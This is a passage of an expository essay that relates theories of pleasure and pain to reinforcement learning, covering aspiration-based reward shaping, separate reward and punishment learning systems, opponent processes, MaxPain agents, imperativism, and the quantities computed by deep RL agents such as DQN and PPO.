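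Suppose a forager chooses between a tree that yields 10 fruits on average and one that yields 9, both with a standard deviation of 2. If her happiness rises evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 fruits, the trees give her an average happiness of 0.10 and 0.09, a gap too small to notice. If she feels happy (1) whenever she gets at least 10 fruits and unhappy (0) otherwise, the better tree makes her happy 50% of the time and the worse one 31% of the time, a gap of 0.19 that is much easier to detect. After heavy rain, when the trees yield 40 and 39, both would make her happy almost every time, so the threshold has to move to 40 for her to tell them apart.

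Rayo and Becker prove that such an all-or-nothing threshold is the best design under their assumptions, and that it should sit at the average result of the best available choice. If good conditions tend to persist, last season's harvest helps set the threshold, so people get used to what they have. If neighbours share the same weather, their harvests also help set it, so people compare themselves with others. A forager who picks only half her usual amount in a drought needn't feel bad if everyone else's harvest also halved.

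Unlike an ordinary expectation, their threshold depends on what the forager could get by choosing well, even if she chooses badly. If she always goes to the worse tree and knows it, her forecast is 9 fruits, but the threshold stays at 10 and she is happy only 31% of the time for the rest of her life. Daswani and Leike prove something similar for agents that learn the value of the best policy while following another. In the lever game, an agent that pulls each lever half the time but compares its results with 8, the value of always pulling left, has an average error of −3 that learning never removes. A theory that uses this kind of error doesn't predict full adaptation, so lasting unhappiness is no objection to it.

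Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested what adaptation does for a learner. Their simulated agents searched small grids for food worth 1 point and learned from an altered reward,

$$f = w_1\, r + w_2\,(r - Q) + w_3\,(r - \rho)$$

where $\rho$ is an aspiration level that the designer sets and the weights $w$ determine how much each part counts. The second term subtracts what the agent expected, and the third subtracts what it aspires to. Dubey and colleagues searched for the weights that earned each kind of agent the most food, measured in points of the original reward:

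| Environment | Plain reward | Minus expectation | Minus aspiration | Both subtractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays in one place | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent lands somewhere random after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Aspirations helped most because they made agents explore. With an aspiration of 0.95, an empty square gives a reward of −0.95, so the agent prefers squares it hasn't visited. Expectations helped mainly when the food moved. An agent that gets 1 point at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99, comes to value the food's location at 100. When the food disappears, that estimate falls slowly, so the agent waits at an empty square. An agent that subtracts both its aspiration and its expectation values the location at about 1.04 and soon leaves.

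Dubey and colleagues assume that an agent's happiness is its altered reward, and by that measure the same agents were less happy. The agent that subtracted expectations was happy at its first few meals and then settled at a steady level, as on the hedonic treadmill. In a simpler game with ten levers whose payouts drifted over time, the most successful agent raised its aspiration at every step, so it collected more and more while its happiness kept falling. When the levers were nearly identical, comparison made the agents less happy without increasing what they collected.

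These results weaken the inference from adaptation to the error theory, because what fades in the simulations is a reward. A theorist who equates valence with reward can therefore explain adaptation by saying the brain subtracts expectations or standards before it produces the reward. The plain agent's TD errors also shrink as it learns, yet that agent was the one that got stuck beside the missing food. So if adaptation evolved for the reasons Dubey and colleagues give, it evolved as a feature of the reward.

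The simulations provide less evidence about whether evolution had to solve the problem this way. In the stable ten-lever game, a standard algorithm that favours options with uncertain value estimates earned more than any agent with aspirations, without lowering any of its rewards. Agents with aspirations did better than this algorithm after a sudden change in payouts, and the agent with a rising aspiration earned the most when payouts drifted constantly.

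## One signed signal or separate systems for reward and punishment

Most of the theories so far put valence on a single scale, with pleasure above zero and pain below it. Standard reinforcement learning likewise treats punishment as negative reward. If the brain instead has separate learning systems for good and bad outcomes, an experience could be pleasant and painful at once without either feeling cancelling the other.

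### Plus six and minus six

Suppose a lever always delivers a sweet worth +6 and an electric shock worth −6. A learner with one signal adds them and records a reward of 0, the same as for a lever that does nothing. A learner with two systems records 6 in its reward system and 6 in its punishment system. If valence is reward, the first learner should feel nothing, and the second should feel both strong pleasure and strong pain.

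The second learner can still recover the single number by subtraction. It can also add the two numbers, which gives 12 for the sweet and the shock and 0 for the idle lever. Only a learner with two systems can therefore tell whether a net value of zero means calm or conflict.

Separate systems also distinguish relief from gain. In the table, the punishment system represents punishments as positive amounts, so its error is positive when punishment is greater than expected.

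| Event | Error with one signal | Reward system's error | Punishment system's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unexpected gain of 6 | +6 | +6 | 0 |
| An expected loss of 6 that never comes | +6 | 0 | −6 |
| An expected gain of 6 that never comes | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| An unexpected loss of 6 | −6 | 0 | +6 |
| The sweet and the shock, both unexpected | 0 | +6 | +6 |
| The sweet and the shock, both expected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

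As the last row shows, adding a second system doesn't help the error theory explain why an announced injection hurts. Both errors vanish once the player has learned what the lever does, but the shock still hurts.

Rewards and punishments also have to be separated before anything adds them together. Sugar on the tongue and a shock to the hand reach the brain along different nerves, so two systems could receive them separately. But a $6 win and a $6 loss settled on the same bill may reach the player as a single zero, with no separate win and loss for the two systems to receive.

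### Opponent processes

Psychologists proposed paired processes long before they had these equations. In *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*, Solomon and Corbit (1974) held that a strong stimulus triggers a quick reaction and then a slower, opposite one. The opposite reaction outlasts the stimulus and grows stronger each time the stimulus returns. A person feels the first reaction minus the second.

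Suppose a drug produces a first reaction of 10. At first the opposite reaction reaches 4, so the pleasure falls from 10 to 6, and the user feels −4 when the drug wears off. After many doses the opposite reaction reaches 8, so the pleasure is only 2 and the after-effect is −8. Solomon and Corbit explained parachuting the same way. Novices are terrified during the jump and stunned after it, whereas experienced jumpers are only tense beforehand and elated for a long time afterwards.

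The second reaction should grow even in someone who foresees every dose, because it doesn't come from correcting a forecast. The theory has trouble explaining why some people's pain gets worse with repetition in the laboratory. It also doesn't support the existence of mixed feelings, because one reaction is subtracted from the other before anything is felt, so two processes can produce one signed experience.

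Daw, Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Opponent Interactions Between Serotonin and Dopamine*, connected the idea to reinforcement learning. They used a form of the TD error that subtracts the average reward per step, $\bar r$, instead of discounting the future:

$$\delta = r - \bar r + V(s') - V(s)$$

In their model, brief changes in dopamine carry this error, and they speculated that brief changes in serotonin carry the matching error for punishment. The slow background levels have the opposite meanings. Because serotonin opposes dopamine, a steadily high level of serotonin can supply the $-\bar r$ term and so signals that average reward has been high, while a steadily high level of dopamine signals frequent punishment.

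A second chemical could signal the size of a loss, which is hard to do with pauses in dopamine firing. According to *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders*, dopamine neurons fire only about four times a second at rest. A quarter-second pause therefore removes about one spike, which can hardly distinguish a loss of 6 from a loss of 60. Bayer and colleagues found that larger disappointments produce longer pauses, so the limit may be less severe than this calculation suggests.

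Later evidence supports parts of the model. Kishida and Sands report that when Moran and colleagues measured dopamine and serotonin in the brains of awake patients placing bets, the two responded in opposite directions. *Differential effects of dopamine and serotonin on reward and punishment processes* (Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of drug studies in people. Dopamine drugs affected learning from reward by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and serotonin drugs affected learning from punishment by about a third. But the serotonin drugs also changed how steeply people discount delayed rewards, which shouldn't happen if serotonin signals only punishment.

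Neuron recordings are harder to fit to the model. Cohen, Amoroso and Uchida (2015) found that most of the serotonin neurons they recorded in mice fired briefly after punishments, which is consistent with the model, but some also fired at cues that predicted reward. The background firing of dopamine neurons didn't differ between rewarding and punishing periods, although under the model it should. Dolan (2024), in *Scientists reveal dopamine and serotonin's opposing roles in fascinating neuroscience breakthrough*, reports a Stanford study in which dopamine acted like an accelerator and serotonin like a brake while animals learned from rewards. Serotonin may therefore oppose dopamine without being the brain's signal for pain.

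### Pain, relief and safety

Ben Seymour and his colleagues tested whether people learn about pain through TD errors. In *Temporal difference models describe higher-order learning in humans* (2004), volunteers saw two pictures in a row and then received a strong or a weak painful stimulus. The first picture usually showed which second picture was coming. Occasionally, a first picture that normally led to weak pain was followed by the second picture that signaled strong pain. In the TD model, the pain prediction error occurs at that second picture, before the painful stimulus. Activity in the ventral striatum and the anterior insula matched these errors.

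This parallels the monkeys' experiments with light and juice, with pain in place of reward. It complicates the search for separate systems because the ventral striatum also responds to good surprises.

In *Opponent appetitive-aversive neural processes underlie predictive learning of pain relief* (2005), the same group kept volunteers in steady pain and taught them which cues came before brief relief. Activity in the amygdala and midbrain followed errors in predicting relief as if relief were a reward, while activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex and anterior cingulate cortex changed in the opposite direction. *Pain and Self-Preservation in Autonomous Robots*, by Piccolo, Dalla Libera and colleagues including Seymour, describes the reward and punishment errors as inhibiting each other in the ventral striatum.

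If they do, the reward system's error in the second row of the table should be positive rather than 0. That would explain why relief feels good and not merely less bad. It also helps explain the stubbed toe, which was a hard case for the progress theory. As the pain eases from 8 to 6, the punishment system can still register a pain of 6 while the reward system registers the relief.

Safety raises the same issue, because a rat that learns to jump before a shock arrives receives no outcome to keep it jumping. Piccolo and colleagues describe one explanation, in which the absence of an expected punishment works as a reward and the reward system then controls the action. On this view, the punishment system learns what is dangerous and the reward system learns how to avoid it.

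### Valence-partitioned reinforcement learning

The neuroscientist Kenneth Kishida's group proposes a stricter division. In valence-partitioned reinforcement learning, two TD learners run in parallel and each ignores the other's outcomes:

$$\delta^+ = \max(r,0) + \gamma^+\max_{a'}Q^+(s',a') - Q^+(s,a)$$

$$\delta^- = \max(-r,0) + \gamma^-\max_{a'}Q^-(s',a') - Q^-(s,a)$$

Each error updates only its own values, at its own learning rate. The agent chooses using the difference, $Q = Q^+ - Q^-$.

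In *Valence-partitioned learning signals drive choice behavior and phenomenal subjective experience in humans*, Sands, Jiang and colleagues (2023) fitted this two-system model and a standard TD model to the choices of 47 people. Each person made 150 choices between pictures. Three pictures paid money or nothing, and the other three cost money or nothing. The two-system model explained the choices slightly better in both groups of volunteers. Its combined log evidence, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, was −3,815, against −3,979 for the standard model. Over about 7,000 choices, this means the standard model typically gave the option a person picked a probability of about 57%, and the two-system model about 58%.

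This result may also have a simpler cause. No picture could bring both gains and losses, so the reward system learned only about the gain pictures and the punishment system only about the loss pictures. Two systems then behave much like one system that learns about gains and losses at different speeds. Sands and colleagues compared their model only with a TD model with one learning rate, so the results support treating gains and losses differently more strongly than they support two separate stores of value.

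The fitted learning rates were about 0.20 for rewards and 0.66 for punishments, though the plausible range for the second was 0.17 to 0.91. Applied to the sweet and the shock, these rates give values of 1.2 and 3.96 after one pull, a difference of −2.76. After ten pulls the difference is still −0.64. A player with these rates would avoid a lever that breaks even, and might stop pulling it before learning that it breaks even.

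On about a third of the rounds, volunteers rated how they felt about the last outcome. In these ratings, an unexpectedly good gain had a weight of 0.92 and an unexpectedly bad loss −1.4. Missing an expected gain had a weight of −0.33, and escaping an expected loss only 0.13. A single signed error can't explain why escaping a loss had only about a seventh of the weight of a gain. But a reward theory can explain much of the pattern, because a missed gain and an escaped loss both leave the player with $0, which is neutral if valence is reward. The volunteers were asked about the outcome, and Parr and colleagues found that such questions increase reward's share in the ratings. Escaping a loss of a dollar may also be a poor stand-in for the end of real pain.

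The brain scans showed overlapping activity for the two kinds of error in the anterior cingulate cortex and anterior insula. Reward errors also appeared in the ventral striatum, and punishment errors in the dorsal striatum. The maps used only the two-system model's signals, so they don't show that this model explains brain activity better than a one-signal model would.

Sands, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Sub-second fluctuations in extracellular dopamine encode reward and punishment prediction errors*, used the same game with three patients who were having brain surgery for tremor. They measured dopamine in the caudate nucleus every tenth of a second and found that it tracked prediction errors for both rewards and punishments, at different times after an outcome. Three patients are too few to settle much, but the finding suggests that one chemical might signal both kinds of error. Romero-Pinto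 and Uchida (2025), in *Tonic dopamine and biases in value learning*, also place the opposition between reward and punishment within the dopamine system. In their model, the background level of dopamine shifts the balance between circuits that learn from good surprises and circuits that learn from bad ones, so the two systems may be two pathways rather than two chemicals.

### Mixed feelings

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether valence has one dimension or two, as Becker, Bräscher and colleagues explain in *The role of hedonics in the Human Affectome*. If it has one, feeling better is the same as feeling less bad. If it has two, someone can feel a lot of both pleasure and displeasure, or very little of either.

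Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo (2001), in *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?*, questioned people before and after they watched *Life Is Beautiful*, a film that is partly a comedy and partly set in a concentration camp. More people reported feeling both happy and sad afterwards than before. Students were also more likely to report both feelings on the day they graduated or moved out of their rooms than on ordinary days.

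A filmgoer who reports both feelings might be switching quickly between them, or she might have a single feeling and know that the film was both funny and sad, much as the calm chess player knows who is winning. Larsen, McGraw, Mellers and Cacioppo (2004) tried to rule out switching in *The Agony of Victory and Thrill of Defeat* by having people report good and bad feelings from moment to moment during a gambling game. When people won less than they could have, they reported both at once.

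These disappointing wins are good evidence that people can have mixed feelings, but they don't require separate systems for reward and punishment. If a player expects 8 and wins 5, the reward is +5 and the error is −3, and a learner with one signal computes both. If people feel reward and surprise separately, as Emanuel and Eldar's scheme suggests, a single signed system can produce a mixed feeling. The better test is a sweet and a shock that cancel out and that the player fully expects, since a single signal then gives zero for the reward, the value and the error.

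Lindquist, Satpute and colleagues (2016), in *The Brain Basis of Positive and Negative Affect*, combined 397 imaging studies with a total of 6,827 participants. They found little evidence that activity in any brain system rises or falls steadily from unpleasant to pleasant states, or that separate systems handle the two. Mostly the same regions were active in both, which fits a third hypothesis, that a general set of regions handles valence flexibly.

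This weakens the suggestion that valence has a natural zero where two separate networks are both inactive. But a scanner averages over many neurons, so two intermingled populations would look like one region that responds to both reward and punishment. *Dissociable responses to punishment in distinct striatal regions during reversal learning* illustrates this difficulty within the striatum. The front of the ventral striatum responded to both unexpected rewards and unexpected punishments, and regions further back responded only to rewards.

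Animal experiments can separate neurons more finely, but they also show no clear boundary between reward and punishment systems. Becker and colleagues describe small "hot-spots" in the rat brain where opioid chemicals increase the pleasure of a taste. Damage to one in the ventral pallidum makes rats react to sugar with disgust. Some sites in the nucleus accumbens switch from producing positive reactions to negative ones when the surroundings become stressful. If the same tissue can produce either kind of reaction, a model with two fixed systems is probably too simple, although the tissue could still carry two separate signals.

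### One ranking for choice

The main argument for a single number is Cabanac's claim that an animal needs a common scale to choose between options. One signed signal provides that scale. Researchers have also found opposed reward and punishment directions inside a language model, which is what one signed scale would look like.

The reply is that the brain can combine pleasure and pain at the moment of choice, and that waiting until then lets it adjust faster when the importance of either changes. Suppose three levers bring pleasures of 6, 2 and 9 and pains of 6, 0 and 8. Pleasure minus pain is 0, 2 and 1, so the second lever is best. If a painkiller then halves the importance of pain, the differences become 3, 2 and 5, and the third lever is best. A learner that stored pleasure and pain separately can switch levers at once, but one that stored only the differences has to try the levers again.

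Both views can therefore explain how choices are made. They differ over what a person feels, which depends on whether feeling arises before or after one signal is subtracted from the other. Solomon and Corbit place it after the subtraction, but if people with mixed feelings really do feel pleasure and pain at once, it must arise before.

Lin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration*, found that combining reward and punishment values may involve more than subtraction. In one of their experiments, option A won 5 Taiwan dollars 69% of the time and option B did so 25% of the time. In other rounds, B was paired with option C, and B brought a loss or a painful stimulus 25% of the time and C did so 69% of the time. A learner with one value for B would average its good and bad results to about 0, compared with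 1.25 if B only won. This should make it easier to prefer A, which is worth 3.44. Subtracting B's punishments at the moment of choice should also favour A.

People instead chose A less reliably than they chose the better option in a similar pair with no link to punishment. The same happened when B was the better option of the first pair, and in both cases the past punishment made people explore more. In the best-fitting model, the interference acted at the moment of choice. A drug that blocks dopamine receptors removed the effect. Rewards didn't disturb learning about punishments in the same way. This is evidence that conflict between reward and punishment has its own effect on behaviour, which would be lost if the two were summed to zero, but it is only weak evidence about whether people felt the conflict.

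### MaxPain

*Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots* (Elfwing and Seymour, 2017) introduced MaxPain, an artificial agent with separate systems for reward and punishment. One system learns values, $Q^+$, that predict rewards on the assumption that the agent will next do whatever brings the most reward. The other learns values, $Q^-$, that predict punishments on the assumption that the agent will next do whatever brings the most punishment. The agent thus learns what to do separately from what not to do, and combines the two sets of values to choose an action.

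The worst-case assumption spreads the negative value of a punishment to earlier moves. Suppose stepping off a cliff gives a reward of −10 and the discount factor is 0.9. An ordinary agent that learns from punishments computes values as if it will step back from the edge, so moving to the edge has a value of 0.9 × 0 = 0. MaxPain computes $Q^-$ as if the agent will step off, so moving to the edge has a value of −9, and the move before that has a value of −8.1.

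These numbers persist after the agent has finished learning, so they fit the dread of a familiar painful procedure better than a TD error does, but they fit the hiker's fading fear less well.

MaxPain explored and learned better than a single learner early on, and behaved much more safely, in a grid-world and a version of a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. Deep MaxPain later extended the design to neural networks. *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024) replaced the strict best and worst cases with softer averages that lean towards them. Wang and Uchibe confirmed in two small simulated environments that warnings spread only when the punishment system leans towards the worst case. *A Story of Two Streams* (2019) keeps the two sets of values entirely separate and varies how strongly each counts, to imitate the reward biases of some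 psychiatric disorders.

In Deep MaxPain and its softer version, the two systems meet only when the agent acts. In Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, each system also learns from the other's preferences, so the part that seeks the goal starts out favouring actions that the pain-avoiding part considers safe. They tested it on a simulated wheeled robot in three mazes, with +5 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for each collision:

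| Agent | Signals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deep Q-learning | One | Longest routes and most collisions |
| Soft Q-learning, averaging over next actions | One | Far fewer collisions, but cautious and long routes |
| Soft Deep MaxPain | Two, combined when acting | Fast early drop in collisions and efficient routes, but erratic safety in the hardest maze |
| Coupled version (2026) | Two, learning from each other | Slower start, efficient routes and steadier safety |

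The soft Q-learning agent had only one signal and still avoided most of the collisions. At the cliff's edge, an agent that averages over its next actions gets 0.9 × −5 = −4.5, a warning about half as strong as MaxPain's. Some of the safety therefore comes from not assuming that the next action will be the best one. The second system adds to this by letting the robot stay cautious around walls without giving up the shorter route.

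## Whether valence teaches, informs or commands

When a robot with a punishment system hits a wall, the collision lowers its stored values, which later makes it less likely to choose routes close to the wall. Theories of valence disagree about which part of such a process corresponds to a feeling.

When a man burns his tongue on a slice of pizza, the pain could be a teaching signal, which makes him wait longer before he bites the next slice. It could be a report of value, which represents how bad the bite is so that he can weigh it against his hunger. Or it could be a command, roughly "less of this", which makes him spit the bite out. One state could do all three jobs, but most theories treat one job as basic and the others as its effects. That choice affects which signals in a machine could count as functional valence.

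### Feelings that shape the next choice

If people learn from their feelings, they should repeat choices that felt good even when those choices earned them nothing extra. This is hard to test because better outcomes usually feel better. In their third study, Parr and colleagues used a sum of money unrelated to the choice to separate how an outcome felt from what the choice earned. They recruited 421 students and analysed data from 323. On each trial, students saw a box holding a win or a loss of $2, then chose between two shapes. Half the time they received the box amount, whichever shape they had chosen. Otherwise they received the shape's payoff of −5, 0 or +5 cents. They then rated how the outcome made them feel.

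Suppose the shape pays 5 cents. If the box held a win, the student expected about $1 on average, so she gets 95 cents less than expected. If the box held a loss, she expected to lose about $1, so she gets $1.05 more than expected. A learner that counted only the shape's payouts would raise the shape's value equally in both cases, but a learner that relied on feelings would favour the shape it chose when the box held a loss.

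The students favoured that shape too. They felt worse about a shape's payout when the box held a win, and were less likely to pick that shape again. Parr and colleagues fitted a model in which past payouts and past feelings could both influence choices. Feelings had a weight of 0.51 and payouts 0.29. Without the effect of feelings, the model no longer reproduced the influence of the box.

The evidence that the two weights differ is weaker than the evidence that both matter. The plausible range for the difference runs from almost zero to 0.45. In the first two studies, payouts counted more than three times as much as feelings, but some options in those games had better payouts than others. In the third study, every shape secretly had the same odds.

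It is also unclear whether the feeling itself caused the learning. The brain might compare each payout with what the student expected, then use the result for both the rating and the next choice. Parr and colleagues reply that if a comparison determines how people feel, it is already part of their emotional response. That is a reasonable use of the term, but it leaves open whether the unpleasantness itself affects learning. They also found that they could predict later choices from the part of the ratings their model couldn't explain. This is some evidence that the feeling matters, though a student who liked a shape would probably both rate its payouts generously and choose it often.

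### Expected feelings

Heffner, Son and FeldmanHall (2021) studied a different teaching signal, the emotion prediction error, which is how an outcome feels minus how the person expected it to feel. Suppose two people each expect $5 from a partner and get $2, so both have a reward prediction error of −3. Both expected to feel +2. One feels −4, an emotion prediction error of −6, while the other still feels +2, so her emotion prediction error is zero.

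In experiments of this kind, people can punish a partner who makes them a poor offer. According to Parr and colleagues, both errors influence how people punish, but the emotion error has less influence in depression. In *Emotion and prediction errors*, Vollberg, Stussi and colleagues review a 2025 follow-up in which Heffner's group recorded electrical activity from the scalp. The group found separate signals for the two errors, but one brain response depended on the size of the emotion error and not on whether the feeling was better or worse than expected. A teaching signal needs that information, so the response may have more to do with attention.

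Vollberg and colleagues also point out that when a model included both the feeling and the emotion error, only the feeling predicted behaviour. People's ratings of their feelings may already include a comparison with what they expected. If the ratings don't, people were responding to the feeling and not to an error in predicting it.

This research gives valence a different place in learning from the one it has in the TD theory. The feeling takes the place of the reward, as in Carruthers's account of the apple, and the error comes from comparing it with a stored expectation $F$:

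$$F \leftarrow F + \eta\,(\text{feeling} - F)$$

Suppose a shower feels like +6 every morning and the learning rate is 0.1. If the error is the feeling minus the stored value, the stored value climbs towards 6 and levels off. If the feeling were itself the error, every shower would add 0.6 to the stored value, which would rise by 219 in a year. A pleasure that persists when fully expected therefore can't be the error that corrects a value estimate. It could still strengthen a habit, because a habit that keeps getting stronger only makes the person more certain to shower.

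### Value or reinforcement

If a feeling takes the place of the reward, it could carry information about how good something is, which the brain then learns from. Parr's (2026) dissertation, *Affect, Learning, and Choice*, argues that the feeling a stimulus produces depends on how desirable the stimulus is relative to some comparison point. This could be because the feeling reflects either the stimulus's relative value or its reinforcing effect, meaning how much the stimulus changes what the person has learned.

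Relative value and reinforcement normally go together, but they differ once there is nothing left to learn. Suppose a sweet is worth 8, the comparison point is 5, and a tone always comes before the sweet. The sweet's relative value stays at 3 however often it arrives, but its reinforcing effect shrinks, as any prediction error does, while the person learns that the tone predicts the sweet. The feeling should therefore last if it reflects relative value and fade if it reflects reinforcement.

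Parr studied people's feelings during classical conditioning, in which one stimulus comes to predict another, as the light predicted juice for Schultz's monkeys. The results were initial evidence that feelings follow relative value rather than reinforcing effects. This is compatible with the experiment with the boxes, since people can learn from a feeling that represents value. But if the comparison point rises with experience, relative value fades as reinforcing effects do, and the two theories become hard to tell apart.

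Other cases suggest that valence and learning can occur without each other. Kahneman's imagined patient with amnesia gasps when his toaster shocks him, but the shock doesn't change which toaster he uses the next day. A defender of the teaching theory could say that the shock still produces a teaching signal, which his damaged memory fails to store. Conversely, Carruthers cites evidence that people can learn to like or dislike things from stimuli they never consciously notice.

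### "More of this"

Imperativism is the theory that a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant because it has the content of a command. People can obey or ignore a command such as "Close the door!", but it can't be true or false. In the philosopher Manolo Martínez's version, the command is about the world. The pleasure of eating an apple amounts to "get more of this apple", and a backache to "get less of this damage". In Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward's version, the command is about the experience itself, "More of me!" if it is pleasant and "Less of me!" if it is unpleasant.

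The second version easily explains painkillers, since taking a pill satisfies the command "Less of me!" without healing the injury. Barlassina also describes someone who eats a hot pepper and gulps milk while knowing that the pepper hasn't damaged her mouth. If the pain were only a judgment that her mouth was damaged, knowing that the judgment was false should have stopped her from drinking the milk. This argument is weaker against Carruthers, who thinks valence represents value without concepts. A stick half in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight, and the pepper could likewise seem harmful to someone who knows it isn't.

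In *The informational profile of valence* (2026), Martínez and Barlassina propose more generally that a mental state is a command if it carries more information about what a creature will do than about what the world is like. Their main example is a study by Mower, in which the pleasantness of a temperature depended on how warm people's bodies were.

Suppose a woman's body is equally likely to be too hot or too cold, and she puts her hand in water that is equally likely to be hot or cold. The water feels pleasant if it is hot and she is too cold, or if it is cold and she is too hot. An observer who knows only that it feels pleasant can predict that she will keep her hand in, but the chance that the water is hot is still 50%, and so is the chance that she is too hot. The feeling carries one bit of information about her behaviour, and none about the water or her body taken separately.

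One could reply that the feeling also carries one bit about whether the water is good for her. Martínez and Barlassina object that "hot water for a cold body or cold water for a hot one" joins unrelated conditions, and that minds don't represent such properties. This isn't convincing, because in both cases the water brings her body closer to its normal temperature. The feeling then carries as much information about value as about behaviour, and by Martínez and Barlassina's own principle such a state is both a report and a command.

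Carruthers accepts that valence might be both a report and a command, but argues that the report is enough to explain how people learn and decide. He also objects that people stare at gruesome accidents, although the command "Less of me!" should make them look away, and that the brain networks that handle valence are largely separate from those that plan actions, where one would expect to find commands. Martínez and Barlassina answer the second objection by saying that valence specifies what to do but not how to do it. They also distinguish commands from intentions. On their view, a marathon runner's exhaustion commands her to stop even though she keeps running. An imperativist could similarly say that people stare at accidents because curiosity overrides the command, but if any command can be overridden, the theory needs an independent way to measure a command's strength.

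Rats with little dopamine are a harder case for the command theory, because they still seem to enjoy sugar but make less effort to get it. Barlassina and Hayward think this kind of separation supports their theory, because their command concerns the experience and not the sugar. But getting more sugar is the easiest way to get more of the experience, so one would still expect the rats to try. On Carruthers's simpler explanation, events can directly trigger urges that are separate from valence, as when a bear makes someone run.

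Several of the theories already described allow valence to be a command. Kahneman's "go" and "stop" signals are close to commands, as is Byrnes's signal that keeps a thought in mind or drops it. Of the quantities in reinforcement learning, the advantage is closest to a command when an agent uses it to adjust its policy, because a positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. But that adjustment affects later choices, whereas a burnt tongue makes the man spit out the pizza at once.

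### Learning and deciding

Many theorists think of valence as a common currency for comparing unlike things. Sripada, in *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* (2026), distinguishes a learning-phase currency from a decision-phase currency. The first represents the value of something as the animal encounters it, and the animal uses it to update stored values or habits. The second represents the value of the available options and guides the choice between them.

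Williams uses the example of choosing a restaurant. Someone may choose a Mexican restaurant over a ramen place because she feels better when she thinks about it. If the food is then tasteless and the service slow, her displeasure may make her less likely to return. The pleasure belongs to the decision phase and the displeasure to the learning phase. Williams points out that neither feeling can be the stored value itself, because feelings happen at particular times, whereas a stored value remains while she sleeps.

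The quantities in reinforcement learning also belong to different phases:

| Quantity | When the agent uses it | What the agent uses it for | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | After an outcome | Computing the error | Learning |
| TD error | After an outcome or news of one | Correcting stored values | Learning |
| Value of an action ($Q$) | Before acting | Comparing options | Decision |
| Advantage | Before or after acting | Comparing options or adjusting the policy | Either |
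| Progress rate | While pursuing a goal | Adjusting effort | Neither, but close to a command |

The dispute about what valence does therefore bears on the dispute about which quantity it is. Reward and the TD error are the natural candidates if feelings mainly teach, but represented value is a better one if they mainly inform choices. The man who spits out his pizza needs a signal that acts immediately, and neither a stored value nor a correction to one provides that alone.

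Imagination makes the division less sharp. Suppose the woman values her evening at 6 before she thinks about dinner, the Mexican restaurant at 8 and the ramen place at 5. With no discounting, imagining each restaurant gives TD errors of +2 and −1. These errors differ by 3, as the two values do, because she subtracted the same 6 from both. TD errors can therefore rank options in imagination even though they average zero in experience. If 6 is also the average value of her options, weighted by how often she chooses each, these errors are the advantages. Relative value of this kind fits Parr's conditioning results and the fact that people often feel something while still deciding.

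The decision-phase theory also assumes that the brain represents value on a common scale, which some researchers doubt. The activity of many neurons rises and falls with value in particular tasks, but Hayden and Niv (2021) consider the possibility that the brain has no such scale. An animal could instead learn by adjusting its tendencies to act, without storing a value for each option. Its feelings could still teach it, but they couldn't inform its choices by representing values on a common scale. Sripada defends the common scale and argues that separating the two phases helps to answer objections to it, including the objection that some actions bypass value altogether.

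The difference matters most for a program that has stopped learning. After training, a program that chooses by comparing $Q$ values can still compute them every time it acts, but it no longer needs to compute a TD error. If valence is a teaching signal, the program then has no functional valence unless it keeps learning in some other way. If valence is a report of value used in deciding, its $Q$ values could still count as valence. If valence is a command, the value must also make the program continue or stop what it is doing, so a score that engineers only record in a log would not qualify.

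## Pleasure and pain in deep reinforcement-learning agents

Engineers can inspect every number an artificial agent computes, so it should be easier to say what each theory would count as functional valence in a program than in a brain. A deep reinforcement-learning agent, which uses neural networks to learn values or a policy, computes most of the quantities in these theories, but often in several versions and sometimes long after the event they concern.

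### Agents that learn values

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned seven Atari games from screen images and changes in the score. The network takes in the last four images and gives a $Q$ for each possible action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest $Q$ and stores what happened in a memory. After each step, the training program draws 32 stored steps at random and adjusts the network to reduce the error on them:

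$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The $\max$ means that the error values the next state as if the agent will take the best action there, whatever it actually does.

If valence is reward, DQN's pleasures and pains all have the same strength, because Mnih and colleagues counted every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1 during training. This let them use one learning rate for all the games, but the agent couldn't tell a large gain from a small one. The training program uses the reward only to calculate the error and doesn't feed it to the network, so on this theory the valence would arise outside the part of the system that plays.

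If valence is represented value, the $Q$ values are the obvious candidate for valence, because the network computes them at every step and they determine what the agent does during and after training.

### Agents with a critic

An actor-critic agent has a policy, called the actor, and a separate estimate of $V$, called the critic. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe PPO, a popular method for training such agents. The agent plays for a fixed number of steps, and the training program then computes the TD error of each step against $V$. It adds up the errors from each step onwards to estimate the advantage of the action taken there:

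$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\lambda$ determines how much later errors count, and is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in models of mood. PPO uses the advantages to adjust the policy, but removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% in one round of training, because larger changes often ruin the policy.

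If valence is the TD error, the total valence of an episode depends on how the episode turns out compared with the critic's first estimate. For example, if the critic values three successive states at 5, 6 and 9 and the agent then gets a reward of 10, the errors without discounting are +1, +3 and +1. They add up to 5, the reward of 10 minus the first estimate of 5, because the estimates in between cancel out. Gershman (2025) shows more generally, in *Subjective functions*, that the discounted errors an agent can expect from a state onwards add up to the state's true value minus its estimated value, provided the estimates stay fixed.

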